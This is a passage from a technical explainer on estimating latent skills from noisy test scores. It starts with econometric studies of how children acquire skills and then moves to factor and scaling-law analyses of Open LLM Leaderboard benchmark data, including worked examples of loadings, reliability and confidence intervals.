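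Suppose five models with capability 140 and five with capability 150, all rated on other tests, attempt a new benchmark of 100 problems. The weaker group gets 1 problem right in 500 attempts, and the stronger group gets 3. The difference in log-odds, divided by the 10 units of capability between the groups, gives a slope of 0.11 with a standard error of about 0.12. If the groups had instead got 100 and 215 right, the estimated slope would have been the same, but its standard error would have been 0.014. The same number of attempts gives a more precise estimate when there are more successes, because the precision of the log-odds depends mainly on whichever is rarer, successes or failures.

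Then a new model gets 15 of the 100 problems right. Extending the fitted curve puts it at about 181, about 30 units beyond the stronger group. The Fieller set, which now includes the uncertainty in the curve's position, contains every θ above about 158 and every θ below about 117, because the estimated slope is less than one standard error from zero. These figures are rough because the normal approximation is poor with so few successes. An analyst who is sure that the slope is positive can discard the lower range and say with some confidence that the new model is well ahead of the older ones, but still has almost no idea how far ahead.

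A single grading error or lucky guess could also change these estimates substantially. If one of the stronger group's three successes should not have counted, the slope falls from 0.11 to 0.07 and the new model's estimated lead over that group grows from about 31 units to about 54. Running the same ten models on more problems this hard would help only slowly, because they would get nearly all of them wrong. Testing a few models that other benchmarks place between 150 and 180 would help more, as would adding easier problems of the same kind that the existing models solve some of the time.

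## Children's skills: how econometrics measures what no test records directly

In the last example, the analyst knew the capabilities of the ten older models. Economists who study how children acquire skills don't know anyone's skill exactly, so they have to estimate both the tests' loadings and the children's skills from the same noisy scores.

### Early or late investment

In *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010) tried to find out whether later help can make up for a bad start in childhood. They used data on 2,207 firstborn white children in the United States. Interviewers visited the families every two years from 1986, while the children were between 0 and 14.

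The proxies for cognitive skill range from birth weight and motor development in babies to mathematics and reading tests at school age. Noncognitive skill means personality, social and emotional traits, and its proxies include ratings of how headstrong or anxious a child is. Investment is also latent, with proxies such as the number of books a child has, how often the mother reads aloud and how often the child goes to a museum. The proxies for parental skill are the mothers' results on aptitude tests and their answers to questions about their self-esteem.

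Cunha and colleagues assume that skill two years later depends on five inputs:

θ_next = [γ₁θ_C^φ + γ₂θ_N^φ + γ₃I^φ + γ₄P_C^φ + γ₅P_N^φ]^(1/φ) × e^η

Here θ_C and θ_N are the child's current cognitive and noncognitive skill, I is investment, P_C and P_N are the parental skills, and η is a random shock. The γs are shares that sum to one. φ sets how easily one input can replace another, measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − φ). When the elasticity is high, extra investment can make up for low current skill, but when it is near zero, the scarcest input limits the child's later skill and adding more of the others barely helps. Each skill has its own equation, with one set of parameters for the years up to age 5 or 6 and another for the years up to 13 or 14.

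### Loadings from three tests

Take three tests of a single skill, with each set of scores centred on zero. Skill has no natural unit, so the analyst borrows the first test's unit by setting its loading to 1:

X₁ = θ + ε₁

X₂ = λ₂θ + ε₂

X₃ = λ₃θ + ε₃

Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, compare this step to choosing kilometres over miles. If the errors are unrelated to skill and to each other, they drop out of every covariance between two tests. Writing V for the variance of θ,

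Cov(X₁, X₂) = λ₂V

Cov(X₁, X₃) = λ₃V

Cov(X₂, X₃) = λ₂λ₃V

Dividing the third covariance by the second gives λ₂, and dividing it by the first gives λ₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives V.

Suppose the three covariances are 80, 50 and 40. Then λ₂ = 40/50 = 0.8, λ₃ = 40/80 = 0.5 and V = 80 × 50/40 = 100. If the tests have variances of 160, 100 and 50, skill accounts for 100, 64 and 25 of these, and error for the rest. The reliability ratios are therefore 0.63, 0.64 and 0.50. We could not calculate these ratios from the single proxy in the first section. Two tests would not be enough either, since they give only two variances and one covariance for four unknowns.

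Three tests give six equations for six unknowns, so the model fits perfectly even when it is wrong. Suppose tests 2 and 3 both involve a lot of reading, and the errors this causes add 10 to their covariance. The analyst observes a covariance of 50 instead of 40, and calculates λ₂ = 1.0, λ₃ = 0.63 and V = 80. The reliability ratios for tests 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.50, 0.80 and 0.63. Tests 2 and 3 look the most reliable because of their shared error, and the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data.

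A fourth test can reveal the problem. If its errors are independent of the other tests' errors, the ratio Cov(X₂, X₄)/Cov(X₁, X₄) gives λ₂ = 0.8 instead of the 1.0 obtained from test 3. Fu and Green recommend such comparisons. They also show that a randomly assigned treatment can replace the third test. If the treatment raises skill and affects the scores only through skill, the ratio of its effects on two tests equals the ratio of their loadings, even when the tests' errors are correlated.

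### The shape of the distribution

These covariances give the variance of skill but not the shape of its distribution, which matters if, say, a small group of children is far behind the rest. Once the loadings are known, two proxies are enough to recover the shape. Dividing each test by its loading gives

W₁ = θ + ω₁

W₂ = θ + ω₂

The method, known as Kotlarski's identity, works with characteristic functions. The characteristic function of θ is c(s), the average of e^(isθ) for each real number s, where i is the square root of −1. It contains the same information as the distribution itself, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs. Write d(s) for the characteristic function of ω₂. If ω₂ is independent of θ, and ω₁ averages zero whatever the values of θ and ω₂, then

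E[e^(isW₂)] = c(s) d(s)

E[iW₁ e^(isW₂)] = c′(s) d(s)

In the second line ω₁ averages out of W₁ and leaves θ, and the average of iθe^(isθ) is the derivative of c(s). Dividing the second line by the first cancels d(s), which is the only trace of the error. What remains is c′(s)/c(s), the derivative of ln c(s). Since c(0) = 1, integrating from zero gives

c(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ E[iW₁ e^(isW₂)] / E[e^(isW₂)] ds )

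Everything on the right is an average of observed scores. A standard inversion then turns c into the density of skill:

p(θ) = (1/2π) ∫ e^(−itθ) c(t) dt

The same cancellation happens with ordinary averages. Suppose a fifth of children have skill −2 and the rest have skill 0.5, so the mean is 0 and the average of θ³ is −1.5. The average of W₁W₂² is also −1.5, however noisy the two tests are, because every term that involves an error averages zero. The analyst can therefore tell that skill has a long lower tail without knowing any child's skill.

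Cunha and colleagues prove a version that covers all skills and investments at all ages together. It allows a test's errors to be correlated across years and the spread of ω₁ to depend on the child's skill. The formula fails if E[e^(isW₂)] is zero for some s, as happens when ω₂ is uniformly distributed.

### Errors that do not simply add

Near a test's ceiling, the error in a score depends on the child's skill. For such cases, Cunha and colleagues build on a 2008 theorem by Yingyao Hu and Susanne Schennach, which allows each proxy to be any function of skill and error.

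The idea is easiest to see when skill has three levels and each test has three grades. Let A be the table whose columns give the chances of each grade on test 1 at each skill level. Let C give the chance of each skill level together with each grade on test 2. If the tests are independent once skill is fixed, the joint frequencies of grades on tests 1 and 2 are M = AC. The joint frequencies that also include grade z on test 3 are M_z = A D_z C, where D_z is a diagonal table of the chances of grade z at each skill level. Multiplying by the inverse of M removes C:

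M_z M⁻¹ = A D_z A⁻¹

The left side comes from the data. The right side has a form familiar from linear algebra, in which the columns of A are eigenvectors and the entries of D_z are eigenvalues. A computer can therefore work out how test 1 responds to each level of skill, although nobody has observed skill. For continuous skills and scores, the theorem replaces the tables with densities and requires that:

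- the densities are bounded;
- the three proxies are independent once skill is fixed;
- the distribution of the first proxy varies richly enough with the second, and that of skill with the first, a condition called completeness that plays the part of an invertible M;
- the third proxy has a different distribution at any two levels of skill, so that the eigenvalues can tell the levels apart;
- some known feature of the first proxy's distribution, such as its mean, median or mode, equals the skill itself, which puts the levels in order and fixes the scale.

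Completeness is hard to check. Cunha and colleagues concede that very little is known about simple conditions that guarantee it outside the classical case. Evdokimov and Zeleneev avoid requiring completeness by assuming that the measurement error is small. They then need only a second variable related to the true value, which may be as coarse as a yes-or-no answer, but their correction is approximate.

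### What the correction changed

Because 2,207 children are too few to estimate the model in this full generality, Cunha and colleagues used maximum likelihood with normally distributed errors, independent across tests and ages, and mostly with normally distributed log skills. They then re-estimated the same equations, treating the least noisy proxy for each input as if it were exact. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

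| | Corrected, early years | Corrected, later years | Uncorrected, early years | Uncorrected, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive skill: share of investment | 0.231 (0.024) | 0.020 (0.006) | 0.067 (0.090) | 0.167 (0.018) |
| Cognitive skill: elasticity | 2.57 | 0.42 | 1.60 | 0.55 |
| Noncognitive skill: share of investment | 0.146 (0.027) | 0.055 (0.013) | 0.099 (0.296) | 0.239 (0.031) |
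| Noncognitive skill: elasticity | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Investment seems to matter mainly in the later years without the correction, but mainly in the earlier years with it. For cognitive skill in the later years, the ordinary 95% interval for investment's share runs from 0.13 to 0.20 without the correction and from 0.01 to 0.03 with it.

If the corrected model is right, the uncorrected share for investment is about eight times too large, whereas simple attenuation would have made it too small. The likely reason is that several inputs are noisy. Error in measuring current cognitive skill lowers that skill's share from 0.90 to 0.66 in the later years. Because the shares must sum to one, the shares of other inputs correlated with skill, including investment, rise. An analyst who knows only that a regression contains measurement error can't assume that every coefficient is too close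 to zero.

Parents also respond to their children, for instance by reading more to a child who is struggling, and this can distort the estimates even without measurement error. When Cunha and colleagues also modelled parents' decisions, investment's share in cognitive skill was 0.26 early and 0.04 late, and the elasticities were 2.4 and 0.45. In simulations based on a related version of the model, the best way to raise average schooling was to invest more in disadvantaged children than in advantaged ones during the early years, whereas a model with cognitive skill alone implied the opposite.

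That policy conclusion changed between drafts. In an earlier manuscript, Cunha and colleagues stressed that investing relatively more in the later years was best for some kinds of disadvantage, but in the final version they favoured the early years for most kinds. The standard errors don't reflect how much the answer depends on modelling choices.

The reliability ratio also varied widely between proxies. It was under 5% for babies' motor and social development and under 1% for sociability at ages 3 and 4. At ages 5 and 6 it was 96% for recognising written words and 94% for reading comprehension, but only 31% for mathematics and 23% for picture vocabulary. The reading tests may really be that reliable, but the three-test example shows another way to get this pattern. If the two reading tests share something specific to reading, the model will treat it as cognitive skill and overestimate the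 reliability of both. The factor the analyst calls general skill at that age may then be largely reading skill.

### A population's skills and one child's skill

The published standard errors are for the shares and φ. If the model is right, 95% intervals based on them should cover the true values in about 95% of large samples. Some estimates, such as the effect of early cognitive skill on later noncognitive skill (0.000, with a standard error of 0.025), are exactly zero because the search reached the edge of the permitted range. For these, 95% coverage is not guaranteed, because the usual interval assumes that estimates can fall on either side of the true value.

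None of these intervals is for an individual child. In the three-test example, even if the analyst knows every loading and error variance exactly, the best weighted average of one child's three scores has an error variance of 22.5. With normal errors, the 95% interval for that child's skill therefore extends about 9.3 on either side of the estimate, almost as much as the standard deviation of skill across children, which is 10. As with a single AI model, narrowing the interval takes more tests of that child rather than more children.

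### Units, anchors and normalizations

A ten-point gain on a reading test has no obvious value, because the points are arbitrary. Cunha and colleagues therefore tie skill to an adult outcome that has its own unit, usually the years of schooling completed by age 19:

schooling = μ + α_Cθ_C + α_Nθ_N + error

If α_C were 0.5, a gain of two units in cognitive skill at the end of childhood would correspond to one more year of schooling. Expressing skill in terms of an outcome like this is called anchoring. It also works for yes-or-no outcomes such as committing a crime, where the scale becomes a probability. Different outcomes give the same skill different scales, and Cunha and colleagues report that the choice of anchor affects their estimates. They estimate the conversion at the end of childhood but apply it to skill at every age, which makes sense only if the skill scale has the same meaning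 at each age.

At every age, Cunha and colleagues fix the origin and unit of the skill scale by setting the average of log skill to zero and the loading of one test to 1. In the main criticism of this approach, *Identification of Dynamic Latent Factor Models*, Agostinelli and Wiswall (2016) argue that repeating these choices each period imposes a real restriction, because the skill equation already ties each period's scale to the next. For example, if every input to the equation equals 5 and there is no shock, next period's skill must also be 5.

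For example, suppose current skill and investment are the only inputs, each with a share of one half. One child has log skill 1 and log investment −1, and another has the reverse, so both inputs average zero in logs. With φ at the corrected early estimate of 0.611, both children's log skill next period is 0.29. With the later estimate, φ = −1.373, it is −0.54. The average can stay at zero for such children only if φ is zero, which is the Cobb–Douglas case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. An analyst who sets the average to zero at every age has therefore constrained the quantity that the study is meant to estimate. Agostinelli and Wiswall reach the same conclusion for a broad class of skill equations, and their simulations show that the resulting estimates are typically biased.

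The choice of unit causes a similar problem. If we double every input and output on the log scale, an equation with φ half as large fits exactly as well, so an elasticity of 2.57 becomes 1.44. If we double only next period's skill, because that year's test awards twice as many points, no equation of this form fits. Freyberger (2025) shows that, with the skill equation used here, the usual choices of scale can make the model wrong, so changing a test's units may change which investments look best.

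Freyberger also proposes calling a restriction a normalization with respect to some quantity if imposing it leaves that quantity's identified set unchanged. By this definition, setting the unit of skill is a harmless normalization for ranking children but not for estimating an elasticity.

The criticism doesn't affect the theorems about recovering the distribution of skill, because they don't use the skill equation. Agostinelli and Wiswall found that simple estimators without the repeated restrictions recovered the true parameters in their simulations, and Freyberger shows that some policy-relevant quantities can be identified without the disputed restrictions. In *Re-Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, Embrey relaxed some of the restrictions, changed the skill equation's normalization and fixed minor discrepancies in the code. The new model fitted much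 better, and some counterintuitive findings reversed. Because Embrey made these changes together, the improvement can't be credited to the normalization alone.

### Confidence bands and correlated errors

Kotlarski's identity describes what unlimited data would reveal, but using it on a real sample means dividing by an estimate that may be close to zero. If the error in W₂ is normal with standard deviation 1, d(s) is 0.61 at s = 1 but only 0.011 at s = 3. The sampling error in an average over 2,207 children is about 0.02, so at s = 3 noise dominates the denominator. The finer details of the skill distribution depend on these high values of s. Zinde-Walsh (2009), in *Errors-in-variables models*, proves for a related regression that the unknown function can change abruptly when the data change slightly, even when it is identified.

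Kato, Sasaki and Ura, in *Robust Inference in Deconvolution* (2021), avoid the division. Multiplying out the identity gives

c(s) E[iW₁ e^(isW₂)] − c′(s) E[e^(isW₂)] = 0

which is linear in the unknown c. They test which distributions of skill are compatible with these equations, allowing for sampling error, and obtain a confidence band for the density of skill. The Fieller set uses the same trick for a ratio of two numbers. In large samples the band's coverage holds uniformly over a wide class of distributions, which is the kind of guarantee that an ordinary standard error lacks when the denominator is small.

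All these methods need errors that are independent across proxies. Hu (2025), in *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models*, relaxes this by sorting the proxies into three groups. Errors may be correlated in any way within a group, as long as they are unrelated between groups. Hu multiplies one score from each group and averages the product. Under certain restrictions on the skills, this average is

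E[X¹_i X²_u X³_v] = Σ_l m¹_il m²_ul m³_vl E[θ_l³]

where l runs over the different skills and each m is a loading. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal then gives conditions under which only one set of loadings, apart from the order and scale of the skills, can produce all these averages. When the loading tables have full rank, it is enough that the number of skills is at most half the total number of scores, minus one. Three groups of four tests can therefore separate five skills, although no group has as many tests as there are skills.

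The method requires each skill's distribution to be skewed, because E[θ³] is zero for a symmetric one, so it would not work with the normal distributions that Cunha and colleagues assumed. Recovering the full distribution of the skills also takes stronger assumptions, either that the skills are independent of each other or that the groups contain enough tests to tell them all apart. The problem is much easier with a single skill, because the analyst can take one test from each group and use the ordinary covariance ratios.

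### Counterparts in benchmark data

Independent errors are probably harder to find among benchmarks than among children's tests, because many benchmarks share source material, question formats or automated graders. Scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for open models, allow a partial check of this. An evaluator who knows which benchmarks share a source could group them and use only covariances between groups. AI developers can also run an experiment that researchers could not run on children. They could give extra general training to randomly chosen copies of a small model and compare how much each benchmark score rises. By Fu and Green's argument, the ratios of these gains would give the ratios of the loadings, provided the extra training doesn't teach the material of one benchmark in particular.

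AI benchmark data are weaker in the number of independent units. Cunha and colleagues had 2,207 children, each with a different mother, whereas a leaderboard with thousands of entries may consist mostly of variants of a few dozen base models. Standard errors that treat the variants as independent will be too small.

A reading test measures much the same thing for one child as for the next, but a benchmark whose questions have leaked into training data becomes easier for later models and may measure their capability less well. A loading estimated on older models then no longer applies. Models also outgrow benchmarks, as children outgrow tests, so evaluators must link old benchmarks to new ones through models that took both. Setting the average capability to zero for each year's models instead would erase the progress evaluators want to measure.

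Anchors are the scarcest of all. The unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index is a convention, and most benchmark scales have no equivalent of years of schooling. Possible anchors include the time a skilled person would need for the same task and the price customers pay. An anchor must also keep the same relation to capability as models improve. Economists can wait to see how much schooling a child completes, but developers usually replace a model before anyone knows what it was worth to its users.

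## The Open LLM Leaderboard: how many capabilities, and how independent the errors

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, scored thousands of open models on the same questions for its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard is probably the closest thing in AI evaluation to a large survey of children. Researchers have used it to estimate how many capabilities lie behind the scores, and it can also be used to check whether the errors are unrelated, as the three-test argument requires.

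The six benchmarks in the first version became too easy for models, so Hugging Face replaced them with six harder ones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,287 submissions to the second version up to 13 March 2025, with nearly 88 million individual answers.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Multi-step reasoning puzzles | 5,758 | 49% |
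| MuSR | Reasoning about long narratives | 712 | 43% |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 531 | 42% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and problem-solving in many subjects | 11,864 | 34% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1,192 | 30% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard school mathematics | 686 | 12% |

The entries include fine-tunes, which are copies of a base model trained further, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. In their coarsest grouping, Hardy and colleagues count 54 architecture families and 714 contributing accounts. The data include no closed models or models from the past year and a half, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

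### Factors and rotation

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations among many scores with a few latent variables, or factors. Ilić (2023) extracted one general factor from the leaderboard's first version and GLUE, an older set of language tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) also fitted factor models to benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three related factors in HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that the general factor and the three related factors all rose with model size.

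Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size and training data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed "observational scaling laws", which replace size with a few weighted sums of benchmark scores. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which captures as much of the variation in the scores as possible. But this method doesn't separate capability from measurement error, so *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the resulting capability estimates overfit the benchmarks they came from.

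Scores alone can't determine which factors an analyst should report. Suppose a benchmark's expected score is 3m + v, where m is mathematical skill and v is verbal skill. Now define a general skill g = (m + v)/2 and a tilt towards mathematics d = (m − v)/2. Then

3m + v = 4g + 2d

The analyst can rewrite every other benchmark in the same way. The two descriptions then predict identical scores, so more data can't help the analyst choose between them. Moving from one to the other is called a rotation. If the K factors may correlate, the analyst has to fix K² numbers by assumption before the loadings have unique values. One way is to decide in advance which questions depend on which factors.

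### Six structures compared

Hardy and colleagues wrote down six such sets of assumptions and fitted each to the data. In the bifactor structure, which they prefer, a model's tendency to answer a question correctly is

y = λg + κs + ε

The general capability g affects every question, while the specific capability s, which is unrelated to g, affects only questions from one benchmark. The model answers correctly if y passes a threshold. The second-order structure also has a general capability, but it affects answers only through the benchmark capabilities, so the balance between general and specific capability is the same for every question in a benchmark.

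Fitting all 20,743 questions at once was not feasible, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted all six structures, and repeated this 400 times. They measured how well each structure reproduced the correlations between questions, using an index of misfit called RMSEA (lower is better). They also used each structure to predict answers held out of the fit. The AUC in the table is the chance that a structure gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the average gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, scored as 0 or 1.

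| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One capability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Single factor | One capability behind every question | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Second-order | Benchmark capabilities related only through a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated factors | One capability per benchmark, correlated in any way | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
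| Bifactor | A general capability plus unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific ones may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The bifactor structure does well on both tests, but the case for a general capability comes from the correlations. The held-out predictions are weaker evidence, because a model's held-out answers on a benchmark can be predicted from its other answers on that benchmark, almost regardless of how the benchmarks relate to each other. Independent factors predict almost as well as the bifactor structure, even though they imply that skill at MMLU-Pro is unrelated to skill at GPQA, which is clearly false.

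The correlated bifactor reproduces the correlations best but predicts badly, which Hardy and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. They may be right, but the drop in AUC is strangely large. Allowing the factors to correlate adds only 15 correlations, estimated from about 3,000 models, yet the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.73. Some of the drop could come from problems in estimating or scoring these structures.

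A further check was to shuffle the questions, so that each "benchmark" became a random mixture, and refit. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, a single factor scored 0.76 and the bifactor model 0.84, but the bifactor model still scored 0.80 with shuffled questions. Nearly half of its advantage over a single factor therefore comes from having more parameters, regardless of how the questions are grouped. Even the correlated bifactor model, at 0.89, is below the traditional standard of 0.95, though Hardy and colleagues warn that fixed cutoffs may not suit data like these.

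In the bifactor structure, the general capability had a median reliability of 0.85 in test data. The specific capabilities for IFEval and MATH had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, and the other four were below 0.3. Each fit used only a small sample of questions, so using more would raise these figures. Still, the data seem to support one broad capability plus narrower ones for following instructions and for mathematics, and provide little evidence of a separate BBH skill. An index with a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, leaves out those narrower skills.

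The difference matters most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by g, after adjusting for size, type of training and contributor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%. They attribute this to noise in the ranking, but part of it may arise because the two rankings measure different things. A model that led the leaderboard because it followed instructions very well would lose that advantage in a ranking by g, even though following instructions is a real skill.

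A good fit also doesn't prove that g exists as a single thing inside the language models. In human data, bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor and to absorb correlated errors into it. Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models.

### Errors that remain correlated

To test local independence, Hardy and colleagues calculated, for pairs of questions, how much the fit would improve if the errors on the two questions could correlate. They then averaged the implied correlations over many random draws of questions to separate consistent patterns from peculiarities of single pairs.

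Correlated errors remained under all six structures. Questions from different benchmarks were generally more strongly related than the structures predicted, though for MuSR and IFEval the structures tended to predict too strong a relationship. Hardy and colleagues suggest that a hidden trait, such as skill at producing the required answer format, could cause the correlated errors. If a trait z raises y by b₁z on one question and b₂z on another, it adds b₁b₂Var(z) to their covariance. If an analyst leaves z out, this covariance ends up in the capabilities or the errors.

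Suppose six benchmarks all have a loading of 1, so that each score is θ plus an error with variance 1. The analyst treats the errors as independent and averages the scores, which gives an error variance of 1/6, or 0.17, and a 95% interval of 0.80 either side of the estimate. But suppose 0.2 of each error's variance comes from a format skill that affects all six benchmarks. Averaging does nothing to that part, so the true error variance is

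0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33

The interval should extend 1.13 on either side, and the analyst's narrower one contains the true θ only 83% of the time. Adding benchmarks that share the same format skill lowers that percentage. With 100 of them, the analyst's interval is very narrow and contains the true θ about 33% of the time. If every benchmark shares the skill equally, the analyst can't detect the problem from the scores.

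### Contributors and model size

Hardy and colleagues also split the variance of the benchmark scores by source. Differences between benchmarks, mostly in difficulty, account for the largest share, 43%. Contributors account for 8.6%, model architecture for 4.2%, and the type of training and deployment for 1.9%. The rest comes from combinations of these sources or is unexplained.

The contributor share looks small partly because benchmark difficulty takes up so much of the total. Difficulty is the same for every model, so it can't affect their ranking. Contributors account for about 15% of the rest. The original share is also a rough estimate, with a 90% credible interval of 4% to 13%, and it depends on how finely one divides the contributors.

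This 9% can include real differences in capability, so it would be wrong to call it measurement error. A contributor is a Hugging Face account combined with whether its models are still available. Some accounts belong to teams with better data or training methods, and their models really are more capable. Others may have trained on benchmark questions. The variance share can't separate these explanations. Both complicate a comparison of architectures, but only training on benchmark questions counts as error when estimating a model's capability.

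Model size accounts for about 40% of the variance on Hardy and colleagues' broadest measure, and this share overlaps with those above. The measure includes both the average effect of size on scores and the variation in that effect between benchmarks, contributors and so on. The average effect contributes about 9 of the 40 percentage points and the variation about 31, calculated from the other figures they report.

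The larger part depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point for model size. Hardy and colleagues measure size as the logarithm of the number of parameters in billions, so a model with one billion parameters has size zero. One contributor's models may improve faster with size than another's. The resulting gap between their average-sized models counts as an effect of size if size is measured from one billion parameters, but as a difference between the contributors if it is measured from the average size. Moving the zero point to the average size would cut the size-linked share from 40% to about 18% without changing any predicted score.

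### Why the size slope has reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.97

To judge whether one scaling law holds across the leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues compare the average slope β with the variance τ² of the slope between settings:

R = β²/(β² + τ²)

R is 1 if every setting has the same slope. For raw scores it is 0.53, so the slope's standard deviation is 94% of its average. For the general capability g it is 0.97, so the standard deviation is about 18% of the average. Removing measurement error appears to make an unstable law stable.

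Much of the difference, however, comes from what each τ² includes. For raw scores, τ² covers variation between benchmarks, contributors, architectures, deployment types and all their combinations, and terms that involve the benchmark make up 53% of it. There is only one g for all the benchmarks, so its slope can't vary between them. That variation has moved into the specific capabilities, whose slopes are much less reliable, with a reliability of 0.57 for MMLU-Pro's specific capability and 0.05 for BBH's.

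Leaving the benchmark terms out of the raw-score calculation raises R from 0.53 to about 0.70, and counting only the variation between contributors raises it to about 0.87. The 0.87 is the fairest comparison with the 0.97 if both measure stability between contributors, which is one of Hardy and colleagues' definitions. Another of their definitions uses variation between random draws of questions, for which the raw-score analysis has no equivalent figure. They warn that the two reliabilities are "not directly exchangeable".

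Both figures do support the narrower conclusion that size predicts what the benchmarks have in common fairly consistently, but is a poor guide to how much a particular benchmark score will rise. Neither R is a reliability ratio in the sense of the first section, because neither gives the share of a score's variance that comes from capability. They also can't supply a confidence interval, because how much a slope varies between settings doesn't determine how precisely its average is known.

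### Letting size inform capability

A general factor that rises so steadily with size might mostly measure size. Suppose mathematical and verbal skill are unrelated among models of the same size, but both increase with size, which accounts for half the variance of each. Across models of all sizes, the two skills then have a correlation of 0.5. A factor analysis that ignores size will find a general factor, even though the skills are correlated only because larger models have more of both.

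This is the main criticism in *Quantifying construct validity*, whose alternative is the structured capabilities model. In this model, size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores, with error. With a single capability and s for the logarithm of size, the simplest version of the idea is

θ = a + bs + u

X_j = μ_j + λ_jθ + ε_j

The term u allows two models of the same size to differ in capability. Ordinary factor models include only the second equation, so they leave out size. Observational scaling laws leave out the measurement error ε_j. Human intelligence research has no counterpart to the first equation, because people have no known parameter count.

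The thesis tests the idea on leaderboard scores, including those for the individual BBH tasks. The structured model fitted better than the factor models on indices that penalise extra parameters, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws. The prediction result is more persuasive than the fit, because predicting new tasks is a harder test than reproducing correlations in the data used for fitting.

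Hardy and colleagues agree that size drives much of g, but their results suggest that g doesn't reflect size alone. In their regression, a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a rise of 1.05 in g. With size held fixed, models labelled "continuously pretrained" score 1.51 lower on g. Some of that gap may still reflect scale, because scale also includes the amount of training data, which parameter count doesn't measure.

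Using size also changes what an interval for a single model means, because the prior now pulls each estimate towards the average for models of that size. Suppose capability has a variance of 0.25 among models of one size, and the benchmarks together measure it with an error variance of 0.25. If a small model's true capability is 1 unit above the average for its size, its expected estimate is only 0.5 units above that average. Its 95% credible interval contains the true value in only about 78% of samples. This matters because an unusually good small model may be the one an evaluator most wants to find.

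### Four skills and 170 families

Cai and colleagues include training data as well as size, and they aim for confidence intervals with proven large-sample properties. They combined both versions of the leaderboard, which gave 12 benchmarks and 285 models in 170 families. A model's skills are

θ = α + βx

where α is a set of skill levels common to the model's family and x contains the logarithm of its size, the logarithm of its number of training tokens (the words and word fragments it trained on), and the product of the two. The expected score on benchmark j is

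m_j = γ_j + (1 − γ_j)σ(λ_jθ + b_j)

where γ_j is the score from guessing, λ_j now holds one loading for each skill, and b_j sets how easy the benchmark is. Scores vary around m_j according to a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with variance

m_j(1 − m_j)/(1 + φ_j)

This is the variance that chance alone would produce on a test with φ_j + 1 independent questions. If φ_j is 99, the benchmark is as noisy as a test with 100 independent questions, however many it really has. Estimating φ_j from the data lets the model include some of the error that a binomial interval leaves out.

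The skill equation has no counterpart to u, so two models from the same family with the same size and training data must have identical skills. Any difference between their scores on one benchmark must then be unrelated to the difference on another. If a better training run made one of them stronger on everything, its errors would be correlated across benchmarks, as in the format example.

Cai and colleagues use four skills, so they have to fix 16 numbers to rule out rotations. They choose four anchor benchmarks and assume each depends on only one skill. MATH is the anchor for mathematics, IFEval for instruction-following, HellaSwag for common sense, and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning. Setting each anchor's other three loadings to zero fixes 12 numbers, and setting each skill's variance across families to 1 fixes the other four.

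This makes the skills easy to name, but the names are accurate only if each anchor measures a single skill. If answering MATH questions also requires following format instructions, the "mathematics" skill will include that ability, and every loading on that skill will change. With only one anchor per skill, no amount of data can reveal this error, because a rotated version of the model would fit equally well.

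The number of skills was also partly a judgment. The Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, was lowest with six skills. But three of the six were highly correlated, and the criterion was almost as low with four, so Cai and colleagues chose four. The anchor for common sense comes from the first version of the leaderboard, and the other three anchors come from the second. Only 98 models appear in both versions, so the estimated correlations between common sense and the other skills depend heavily on those models. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the missing scores could bias the results if whether a score is missing depends on what it would have been.

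### What the intervals cover

Cai and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters as the number of families N grows, with the number of benchmarks and the number of models in each family held fixed. They also prove that the errors become approximately normal, with standard errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so going from 100 to 200 independent families would narrow the confidence intervals by about 29%. Because only the number of families grows, the intervals are for parameters that all families share, such as loadings and scaling slopes.

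The published slopes on model size, with standard errors in brackets, are 0.43 (0.05) for mathematics, 0.19 (0.06) for instruction-following, 0.84 (0.06) for common sense and 0.66 (0.11) for reasoning. The slopes on training tokens, in the same order, are 0.77 (0.09), 0.32 (0.09), 0.38 (0.08) and 0.45 (0.15). Mathematics appears to benefit most from more data, and common sense from larger models, although the interaction between size and data slightly complicates the comparison.

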